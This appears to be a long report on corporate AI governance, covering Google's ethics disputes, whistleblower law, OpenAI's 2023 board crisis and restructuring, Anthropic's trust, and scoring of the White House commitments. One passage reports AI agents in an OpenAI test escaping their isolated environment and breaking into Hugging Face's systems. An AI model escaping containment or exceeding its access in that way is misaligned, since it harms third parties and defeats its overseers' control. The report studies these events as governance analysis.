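The evidence that Google softened other papers is clearer. Dave and Dastin reported for Reuters in December 2020 that Google had introduced an extra review that year for "sensitive topics", including bias in its own services. In at least three cases, Google had asked authors not to portray its technology negatively. A manager told researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone" in a paper on recommendation systems, the kind that choose videos on YouTube. The draft had warned that such systems could promote disinformation and unfair results. The published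 version said they could promote accurate information and fairness, and the researchers had removed all references to Google's products.

Dave and Dastin could not determine whether Gebru's paper went through this review. Dean pointed out that Google's researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year, so the company was not suppressing the whole subject. But customers and legislators can only respond to risks they know about, and in this case Google's researchers had described a risk that readers of the published paper would not have seen.

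### Mitchell's dismissal and Google's changes

According to the campaign group No Tech For Tyrants, 2,695 Google employees and 4,302 outside supporters signed a letter protesting Gebru's removal. Her team demanded that Google take her back. It also wanted Kacholia removed from its reporting line, according to a Bloomberg story in Fortune (2020). Google didn't reinstate Gebru.

In January 2021 Mitchell ran a program to search her work email for examples of discrimination against Gebru. Google suspended her, then fired her on 19 February. It said she had broken its code of conduct and security policies by removing confidential business documents and other employees' private data. Mitchell told CNN that most of this was news to her. *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group* (Kahn, 2021) reports that the staff union had already said it was concerned that Google was retaliating.

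Most companies would discipline a manager for copying colleagues' private data, so Google's stated reason is serious if accurate. Outsiders can't check it because Google did not publish its findings. The rule against such copying also makes it difficult for employees to gather evidence against their employer. Frances Haugen's disclosures about Facebook, for example, depended on copied documents.

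On the day Google fired Mitchell, Dean told staff the company should have handled Gebru's exit with more sensitivity. Human resources staff would now review sensitive departures, vice presidents' performance reviews would take diversity into account, and Google would more than double the staff who worked on retaining employees. Google had already put ten teams working on ethics, fairness and accessibility under Marian Croak, an engineering executive. Gebru said Google was now doing some of the things she had asked for, but without holding anyone accountable.

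Google's researchers did not gain more independence. Dean promised firmer guidance on research priorities, and a Google source told Simonite this would mean lawyers and product teams getting more involved in sensitive projects. The affair did Google some harm. Bengio left for Apple, a leading conference on fairness in AI dropped Google as a sponsor, and Dean admitted to a "reputational hit" among people interested in AI ethics. But these people were a small part of Google's market. Soon afterwards, Google announced that language models would play a larger part in search.

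### The outside council that lasted nine days

Google had also tried asking outsiders for advice. On 26 March 2019, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) named eight people to consider hard questions under Google's AI Principles, such as the use of face recognition. They included a philosopher, a privacy researcher and a former US diplomat. The council was to meet four times that year and publish a summary of its discussions.

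BloombergQuint's *Google Scraps New AI Ethics Council After Outcry* reported that within a week one member had declined to serve and Google employees were petitioning against another, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. Critics accused her of hostility to transgender people and immigrants. On 4 April Google closed the council, saying it could not work as planned "in the current environment".

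The protest shows that employees could make Google reverse a decision, but it also deprived the company of a source of outside criticism. James's defenders could fairly say that a council meant to represent the public needed conservatives. But the council could only advise, so it could not have stopped a product even if all eight members had stayed. Google promised to find other ways to get outside opinions.

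### Interviews with ethics staff at other companies

In *Owning Ethics*, Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd (2019) describe similar weaknesses, drawing on interviews across the industry with "ethics owners", their term for employees whose job is to handle a company's ethical problems. They identified three beliefs that limit this work: that technology can solve most problems, that talented engineers are best placed to find the solutions, and that a company can do only what the market allows. An ethics owner who shares these beliefs will find it easier to propose a new testing tool than to argue that the company should drop a product.

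*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. One author was a Google researcher. Most product teams were friendly to ethics staff and agreed with their aims, but product managers controlled time and money, and their companies judged them on launches and on measures such as revenue or monthly users. Ethics staff could recommend a delay but seldom impose one, and teams often consulted them only after training a model, when changes were expensive.

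One interviewee had been an intern at a company that depended on engagement. His team had to find strong evidence that leaving a harmful feature alone would lose the company more money than restraining it. He never saw anyone produce such evidence. The company also kept reorganising its teams, so he had three bosses in three months and lost access to people who knew what others had already tried.

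This can lead to decisions that are bad even for the company. Suppose a month's delay costs $1 million and removes a 10 percent chance of a failure that would cost the company $20 million. The delay prevents an average loss of $2 million, so the company should wait. But the delay hurts the product manager's results this quarter, while the failure might come after a reorganisation has moved the manager elsewhere. If the company would hold the manager responsible for a failure less than half the time, launching looks better to the manager. Launching is even worse if the failure would also harm people outside the company.

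Some interviewees got around the problem by presenting ethical concerns as product quality concerns. One, who very rarely used the word "ethics", told product teams she was there to help them "make a better product". This works when the company and the public want the same thing, as with the repairs to face analysis software. It works less well when the safest choice is to leave AI out of a feature, which several interviewees said was sometimes the right answer.

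Ordinary engineers have similar difficulties. *It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) found that even relatively powerful engineers often could not resolve their ethical concerns, because of insecure personal circumstances and their employers' incentives. Its 115 survey respondents and 21 interviewees came from five continents, and some worked for non-profits or companies outside technology, so the problem is not confined to Silicon Valley. In another survey of 421 developers, described in IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026), more than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company.

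We can't tell from these studies how often companies overrule their ethics staff. People with grievances may be more willing to talk, although Ali and colleagues also contacted more than 150 people, many of whom declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. The interviews are better evidence of how ethics staff lose arguments, and they are fairly consistent on this. Gebru's case was unusual mainly because it became public and ended abruptly.

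### Teams that closed and products that changed

In March 2023 Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton reported that Microsoft had laid off the last members of its ethics and society team, which helped product designers apply the company's principles. The team had about 30 people in 2020 and about seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. In a recorded meeting about the reorganisation, a vice president said that senior executives were pressing to get OpenAI's latest models to customers very quickly. *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024) quotes Microsoft's defence that it had moved people into "the individual product teams that are building the services". Microsoft also kept a separate Office of Responsible AI, which wrote its internal rules.

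In November 2023 Meta broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of its members to the group building generative AI products. Meta said the staff would continue to work on preventing harm. The two companies' argument has some merit, since the people Ali and colleagues interviewed had more success when they joined a project early. But an ethics specialist on a product team usually answers to a manager under pressure to launch, and may find it harder to recommend a delay.

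But internal review has changed products. According to Simonite, Mitchell and Gebru's team noticed that Gmail's suggested replies assumed an engineer was "he", and the feature stopped using gendered pronouns. The team also helped persuade Google to limit a face recognition service to identifying public figures for approved media customers. Microsoft and Amazon were selling much broader services at the time, so Google gave up potential revenue.

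In June 2022 Microsoft stopped offering new customers software that claimed to infer people's emotions from their faces, and gave existing customers a year to stop using it. Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer, said experts inside and outside the company had pointed to the lack of scientific agreement on what emotions are and the difficulty of reading them across different populations. Microsoft made the change alongside a new version of its internal standard, which its product teams had to follow, so Crampton's office had authority that many of the interviewees lacked. Microsoft also gave up relatively little, since the decision affected one feature whose accuracy was in doubt.

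On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, working with two Israeli publications, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft's terms forbid using its services for mass surveillance of civilians. An earlier review by the company had found no evidence that the military had used Microsoft's technology to harm people in Gaza. Employees had been protesting for months, and in late August several of them occupied the office of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. Microsoft fired some of the protesters.

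On 25 September Smith announced that a new review had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, and that Microsoft had cut off some cloud storage and AI services to the unit. He thanked the newspaper and said its sources had information the company could not get because it does not look at customers' content. Microsoft acted against a government customer without a court order, which is evidence that companies respond to public values. But reporters discovered the breach after Microsoft's review had missed it, and the company kept its other contracts with the Israeli military. The Guardian also reported that the unit had moved its data within days of the August article and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead.

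### Legal protection for AI whistleblowers

American whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, but much of what worries AI employees is legal. Contracts can also discourage them from speaking out, as OpenAI's exit agreements did until 2024.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, fills part of the gap. It forbids developers of the most powerful models to punish employees for reporting a serious danger to the authorities or to a manager who can act on it, but it protects only staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. The danger must involve a catastrophic risk, defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns and monthly updates on what has been done about those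 concerns. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and recover legal fees.

A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors across the country who report AI security flaws or substantial dangers to public safety, even if no law has been broken. Employers could not make staff sign this protection away. The bill lapses in January 2027 unless the current Congress passes it.

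In the European Union, whistleblower protection has explicitly covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects contractors and former employees as well as current staff, and in some circumstances people who go to the press, for example if they reported a breach to the authorities and the authorities did nothing. The EU's AI Office also runs a confidential reporting channel.

None of these rules would clearly have protected Gebru's paper. The energy use and biased training data it warned about do not meet California's definition of a catastrophe, and she wanted to publish her warnings rather than report them to a regulator. US law already forbade retaliation against employees who complain of discrimination, as both she and Mitchell had done, but it did not give them a right to publish research that Google wanted to withhold.

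## OpenAI's attempt to put a nonprofit in charge

OpenAI's founders gave a nonprofit board with a duty to humanity the power to dismiss the chief executive, whereas Google's executives could dismiss the people who were supposed to criticise its products. OpenAI's board used that power in November 2023, but within five days the chief executive was back and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving.

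### The nonprofit and its capped-profit company

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its founders, who included Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, said they wanted AI to benefit humanity and did not want to depend on making money. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so the board chose its own members and appointed the laboratory's leaders. Outsiders could legally challenge the board only through the attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated. The attorney general represents the people a nonprofit exists to benefit. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

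In 2018 OpenAI published a charter about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI was worried that developers would race to build AGI without time for safety. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

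Few companies have promised anything as expensive as OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a rival that shared its values and was close to building AGI. The promise also addressed the right problem, since in Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, teams take more care when they are less opposed to a rival winning. But OpenAI would decide whether a rival met those conditions, and no outside body could make OpenAI stop.

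Training large models soon required more money than donors would give. In 2019 OpenAI set up a company that could take investment but capped what investors could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, so $10 million could return up to $1 billion, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* says the cap was meant to remove the incentive to pursue unlimited profit and risk releasing something catastrophic. But an investor whose returns were far below the cap had the same reasons to want growth as an investor in any other company.

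The nonprofit's board kept full control of the new company, and investors, including Microsoft, had no vote on who sat on the board. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion since 2019 and was reportedly entitled to about 49 percent of the profits, according to The Decoder.

### Five days in November 2023

The board had six members. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at OpenAI, and Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner did not. Any four of them could remove the chief executive without consulting staff or investors.

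On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. Brockman resigned the same day. The board said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave no examples. Microsoft heard of the decision only minutes before everyone else. The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive.

On Saturday investors pressed the board to take Altman back. OpenAI's chief operating officer told staff that Altman had not been fired for wrongdoing or over any problem with safety or finances, which left them even less sure why he had been.

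On Sunday Altman came to the office to negotiate. The talks failed, and the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Late that night Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft.

On Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow the two men unless the directors reinstated them and resigned. The signatories wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. Sutskever signed too, and said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal.

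Late on Tuesday the two sides reached a deal. Altman returned as chief executive, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary.

Staff had a lot of money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital had been preparing to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value earlier that year. The dismissal put that sale in doubt.

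### Why the power to dismiss was not enough

The board could decide who ran OpenAI, but it could not stop the staff from leaving. California does not enforce contracts that stop people from joining a competitor, so hundreds of researchers could have moved to Microsoft within weeks. Microsoft also supplied the computers OpenAI used to train and run its models, and had a licence to much of OpenAI's technology. If the directors had refused to reinstate Altman, he and most of the staff could have continued the same work at Microsoft, which no nonprofit controlled. A director who cared only about the mission might reasonably have concluded that reinstating him would damage it less.

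Employees are one of the groups expected to keep a company in line with public values, but their pressure helps the public only when they want what the public wants. Employees at Google and Microsoft had protested against harmful uses of technology. At OpenAI, employees used the same power to defeat the nonprofit board, which was supposed to represent the public.

Defenders and critics of the directors agree that the board explained itself badly. Toner said in a podcast in May 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes and had not told it that he owned OpenAI's start-up fund. She also said that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Fewer employees might have signed the letter if the board had told them this on the first day.

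Staff had reasons besides money. Many trusted Altman and thought the board was about to destroy years of their work. They wrote that the directors were not competent to oversee OpenAI, and complained that the board had told executives the company's collapse could be consistent with its mission. That was arguably true, since the nonprofit had a duty to humanity, but it was unlikely to reassure employees. Microsoft said it would match their pay, so leaving might have cost them less than it seemed. Altman's return served both their loyalty and their self-interest, so we can't separate the two motives.

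These events also don't clearly show whether a board could stop a dangerous product. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, notes that an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to safety concerns. The reviewers, from the law firm WilmerHale, found that the board had acted within its powers but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Toner and McCauley argued in *The Economist* in 2024 that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit. Taylor and Summers disputed their account and cited the review. But if a board cannot dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts, it would probably find it even harder to stop a profitable product.

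### Computing power and silence

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. It promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years, but did not say exactly how or when the team would receive it. Because the promised amount was fixed, it became a smaller share of OpenAI's computing power as the company grew. If the total doubled every year, the team's share would fall from 20 percent to 2.5 percent in three years.

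Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received anything close to the promised fifth of computing power and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more. The team's leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned earlier that month. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed that there was much more to do and said the company was committed to doing it. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work to other groups. Computing power given to the team could not be used for products, and only OpenAI's own employees could tell whether the company was keeping its promise.

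Former employees had a strong reason not to speak about such things. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that month that OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company or reveal the promise itself. Anyone who refused could lose vested equity, meaning shares in the company that they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former AI governance researcher, refused to sign, though he expected this to cost his family about 85 percent of its wealth.

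Altman said he had not known about the threat to vested equity and was embarrassed by it, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity. Vox then published company documents he had signed that gave OpenAI the power to take it back. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI released most former employees from the agreements and said they would keep their equity.

Publicity led OpenAI to drop the exit agreements within days, but it did not get the Superalignment team its computing power. OpenAI gave up little by dropping the agreements, and keeping them would have deterred the researchers it wanted to hire.

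### The public benefit corporation of 2025

By late 2024 investors wanted ordinary shares without a cap on returns. OpenAI proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. In March 2025 it announced a $40 billion investment led by the Japanese company SoftBank. The investment could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year.

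Directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation must balance profit, the company's stated public purpose, and the interests of people the company materially affects. Only shareholders can sue them for failing to do so, not members of the public whom the company harms. Those shareholders generally need to own at least 2 percent of the shares. If the company is listed, $2 million worth is enough when that is less than 2 percent. This structure therefore gives a board more legal freedom to put the public first, but little pressure to do so.

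The plan needed the cooperation of the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control after the attorneys general pressed it to do so. They withdrew their objections in October 2025 in return for conditions. The table below draws largely on the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a group that had campaigned against the original plan. The statement compares the old, proposed and final structures.

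| | Who appoints the company's directors | What comes first | Investors' returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped-profit company, 2019–2025 | The nonprofit's board runs the company directly | The mission | Capped |
| Proposal of December 2024 | Shareholders, with the nonprofit in a minority | Directors balance the mission and profit | No cap |
| Public benefit corporation, since October 2025 | The nonprofit | The mission on safety and security, a balance on everything else | No cap |

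According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owned 26 percent of the company when the deal closed, a stake worth about $130 billion. Microsoft owned roughly 27 percent, and current and former employees and other investors owned 47 percent. The Foundation's control comes from a separate class of stock. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, points out that the Foundation would keep control of the board even if it sold its 26 percent.

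The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, on safety and security. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if it meets the company's own risk limits, and the committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board. OpenAI must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to give up control or change the company's mission. Either side can take a dispute to a court in San Francisco. These conditions are much stronger than the 2018 charter because a public official can enforce them.

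The Foundation's control of the board is also weaker than it looks. It can appoint and remove the company's directors, but other shareholders can also remove them with a two-thirds vote. They can remove up to a third of the board this way in any 12 months. Assuming one vote per share, the other shareholders held 74 percent of the votes in October 2025, so about nine in ten of their votes would have been enough to remove a director against the Foundation's wishes. They would have needed Microsoft's votes, and the Foundation would have chosen the replacement. But a director who wanted to slow the company down would know that investors could remove them.

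The two boards also have nearly the same members. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026. To overrule the company's board, the other nine would have to reverse a decision they had helped to make. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

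The Foundation also has a large financial interest in OpenAI's growth. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) gives that figure for the end of 2025 and puts the Foundation's grants that year at about $41 million. The share rights give it more stock if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which requires growth of about 17 percent a year. Not For Private Gain argues that this could lead the safety committee to favour speed. The Foundation could spend the money on good causes, and it plans to give away $25 billion. But it is also supposed to be able to stop a release, and it would become poorer if doing so hurt the share price.

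In May 2025, Altman defended ending the profit cap by saying that it had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not with many companies competing. Competition makes it less likely that one company's investors will collect most of the gains from AGI, but it increases the pressure to release quickly, which the cap was also supposed to reduce.

Some of OpenAI's older promises have weakened. In *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, Gioino (2026) reports that the company dropped the word "safely" from its mission when it restructured. The attorneys general made the new company adopt the charter as its principles, including the promise to stop competing with a safer rival. But Euronews (2026) reports that this promise is missing from the new principles OpenAI published in April 2026. The charter is still on OpenAI's website, and Not For Private Gain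 (2026) has asked the company to confirm that it still intends to keep the promise.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018, later founded a rival, xAI, and sued OpenAI in 2024. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that he had given the nonprofit $38 million and accused Altman and Brockman of turning it into a money-making business without his knowledge. The OpenAI Foundation and Microsoft were also defendants at the trial. Musk wanted the court to force OpenAI to become a nonprofit again, according to CGTN (2026).

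On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-person jury in Oakland took two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal. The jurors did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding, saying that there was substantial evidence for it. She said she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot" (Fortune, 2026). Musk said he would appeal.

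The evidence embarrassed both sides. In private notes from 2017, Brockman wrote that telling Musk the founders were committed to the nonprofit would have been a lie if they became a for-profit within months. OpenAI said Musk's lawyers had quoted the notes out of context. It also published emails showing that Musk had accepted in 2017 that OpenAI needed a for-profit company and had wanted majority control of it. He later proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, his car company. So within two years of announcing the nonprofit, the founders were discussing how to leave that model, and they disagreed mainly about who would be in charge.

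Sutskever's sworn testimony also filled in much of what the board had left out in 2023. Before the dismissal, he had sent the three outside directors a 52-page memo, based largely on material from Murati, that accused Altman of repeatedly lying and setting executives against each other. He also testified that during the crisis the directors had discussed merging with Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees, and having Anthropic's leaders take over. This was perhaps the closest OpenAI has come to combining with a company that presented itself as more careful, but the merger did not happen.

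### What the safety committee has done

Kolter's testimony at the trial is some of the best evidence for the new structure. Not For Private Gain quotes him saying that the safety committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models, and that its requests for more information had caused other delays. He said that nobody at the company had resisted. These delays show that the committee has used its powers. In 2025, Weissman said there was no evidence that it had. But the quoted testimony doesn't give the dates, reasons or length of the delays, so we can't tell how much they cost OpenAI or whether it would have delayed the models anyway.

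More worryingly, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that AI agents it was testing had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 agents took part. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it was unnecessary. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later OpenAI resumed the tests. OpenAI took a week after the attack on Hugging Face to realise that its own models were responsible.

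Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee had heard about the earlier incidents. OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation, but the committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have their own staff. The power to halt a release is also less useful if the harm happens during testing, before anyone asks the committee to approve anything. Stokel-Walker adds that under OpenAI's safety framework, an internal group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, but the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe to release. The committee has to step in if it disagrees.

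### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders also wanted a structure that could withstand commercial pressure. Their company is a public benefit corporation, but Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that they thought this was not enough, because the form allows directors to consider the public interest without making them accountable to the public. Anthropic therefore created a trust with five seats for trustees who have no financial stake in the company. The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. The trust's power comes from a special class of shares, described in Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The shares pay nothing, but they allow the trust to elect and remove some of the company's directors, currently four out of seven.

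In early October 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found that one of the four seats that made up the trust's majority on the board was vacant. The trust had chosen three of the six sitting directors. The others were Dario Amodei, the chief executive, his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, and a director elected by investors. Because Dario Amodei could break a tie, these three could have outvoted the trust's three.

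Anthropic became a listed company on 19 November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for the share sale, confirms that the trust elects a majority of the board. It also describes a special share that gives the seven co-founders 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reports that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes, and that the plan was partly meant to protect them from outside shareholders.

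Reuters described further details of the filing in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Because the trust controls the board, Nasdaq's rules exempt Anthropic from having a fully independent committee to nominate directors, and Daniela Amodei will sit on that committee. Once most of the founders have left, directors will serve three-year terms, with about a third up for election each year, so outside shareholders would need longer to take over the seats they vote on. If someone else obtained the trust's shares, the directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit purpose.

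Unlike OpenAI's safety committee, the trust has no stated power to halt a release. It can replace directors who make bad decisions, but this takes time and may happen after the release. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit rule that release decisions go to the board. He called the arrangement one of the most interesting experiments in corporate governance, but also a gamble on the character of five people, some of whom the founders had helped to choose.

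Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The trust agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot check the exact terms. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the new filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. That would protect the company from trustees who had lost touch with its work. It would also weaken the trust in a dispute like OpenAI's in November 2023, when nearly all the staff sided with the chief executive. Anthropic's employees might only need to vote with the founders to get their way, rather than threaten to leave as OpenAI's did.

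## The White House commitments of 2023 and how far companies kept them

OpenAI and Anthropic each designed a structure to restrain itself. In July 2023 they also joined five other companies in making eight promises to the White House. More companies later made the same promises, so researchers could compare how well each company kept them.

### Eight promises and sixteen companies

President Biden announced the commitments on 21 July 2023. The first seven signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) records. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) added Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI on 12 September. Apple signed in July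 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). In plain words, the companies promised to:

1. have their own staff and outside experts test new models for dangers by trying to make them misbehave, which is known as red-teaming
2. share information about risks with each other and with governments
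3. protect the weights of unreleased models, the learned numbers that let anyone who copies them run the model
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws
5. help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, for instance with watermarks
6. publish what their models can and cannot do, and what people should and should not use them for
7. give priority to research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
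8. build AI that helps with major problems such as cancer and climate change

Biden called the commitments "real" and "concrete" in the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), but Claims Journal (2023) noted that they didn't specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. They also didn't define how much testing was enough or require a company to hold back a model that tested badly. A company could keep most of these promises without withdrawing a product or losing a customer.

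In the official text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), any commitment that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful than any already released, including GPT-4. A company that stayed behind the leaders could therefore keep releasing models without having to test them under the testing commitment. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the version for the September signatories, instead covered any model more powerful than the company's own best.

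The White House described the commitments as a "bridge to government action", and the companies intended to follow them until regulations covered the same issues. President Biden issued an executive order on AI in October 2023, but President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. The companies' promises remained in place, but with less legal backing than the White House had planned. Several of the companies had by then made further promises at a summit in Seoul.

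### How researchers scored the companies

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on what each had made public by 31 December 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on their wording. For each indicator, they searched the company's own publications, such as technical reports, policies and blog posts, and ignored leaks and press reports. A company got the point only if these documents gave enough evidence that it had done what it promised.

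Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and initially agreed on 76 percent. The whole team then settled the disagreements. Two people answering at random would have agreed on about half, so a fair number of the scores could reasonably have been different. Each point is worth 3.3 percentage points of a company's score, which makes small differences between companies unreliable.

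One indicator is based on the promise to limit access to model weights "to those whose job function requires it". Wang and colleagues required the restriction to apply specifically to weights. The table shows how they applied this rule to five companies.

| Company | What the researchers found | Point |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | An internal service controls access to sensitive resources, including weights | Yes |
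| Google | Only staff with a business need have access | Yes |
| Anthropic | Its safety policy covers access management but does not specifically mention limiting access to weights | No |
| Cohere | Only authorised staff can reach its cloud infrastructure | No |
| Inflection | It restricts access to data and code | No |

Google's point looks generous next to Cohere's zero, since the reason given for Google's point doesn't mention weights either. Anthropic got no point here, but it got one for describing other security measures designed to protect its weights. OpenAI scored 67 percent on the weights commitment because it met two of the three indicators, missing the one on detecting insider threats.

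Companies scored an average of 52 percent overall in the published version of the study by Wang and colleagues. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, or 25 points out of 30. Apple came last with 13 percent, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The companies did worst on protecting model weights. They averaged 17 percent, and 11 of them, including Palantir, scored zero. In the study's detailed tables, however, Palantir gets full marks because the researchers did not think it built frontier models. This raises the average to 23 percent, which is still the lowest for any commitment.

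Some companies also got points for promises that did not apply to them. Eight companies whose main models don't produce sound or images received all four points for watermarking. These points, together with Palantir's three for weights and one of Amazon's for audio, make up about a seventh of all points awarded. Excluding them lowers the average from 53 percent in the detailed tables to about 50.

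The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45. Signing early probably doesn't explain the gap, because both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, and Inflection also signed in July but scored 37 percent. The other six July signatories had the six highest scores, and all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for companies building the most advanced models. Forum membership earned a company up to two points, but this explains at most 7 percentage points of the 34-point gap between members and the other companies. The six had larger safety teams and faced more public scrutiny than most of the others, which may be why they had more evidence to publish.

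### What a missing point means

A company that publishes nothing may still be keeping its promise. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that only the sixth commitment required companies to publish anything, and a company has a good reason not to describe its defences against theft in detail. A score of zero for model weights therefore shows only that the researchers found no public evidence of protection, not that the weights were easy to steal.

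They argue that a public promise should come with a way for the public to check it. Among other things, they recommend that companies report, six months after signing, what they have done about each commitment. They also want precise wording, and different promises for companies that do different things. Secrecy is a weak excuse for publishing nothing, since at least one company met each of the indicators on weights. Anthropic has a web page that lists its commitments and what it has done about each. That makes its claims easier to check, although a company can still describe its own conduct too favourably. Salesforce, for example, credited itself with rewarding outsiders who report flaws, but did not say that its reward programme covered its AI systems.

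The scores can also be too high. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though they noted that encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the company from detecting child sexual exploitation. Meta's chatbot rules on "sensual" conversations with children became public only after the cut-off. OpenAI earned the point for advancing safety research despite the reported shortage of computing power on its Superalignment team.

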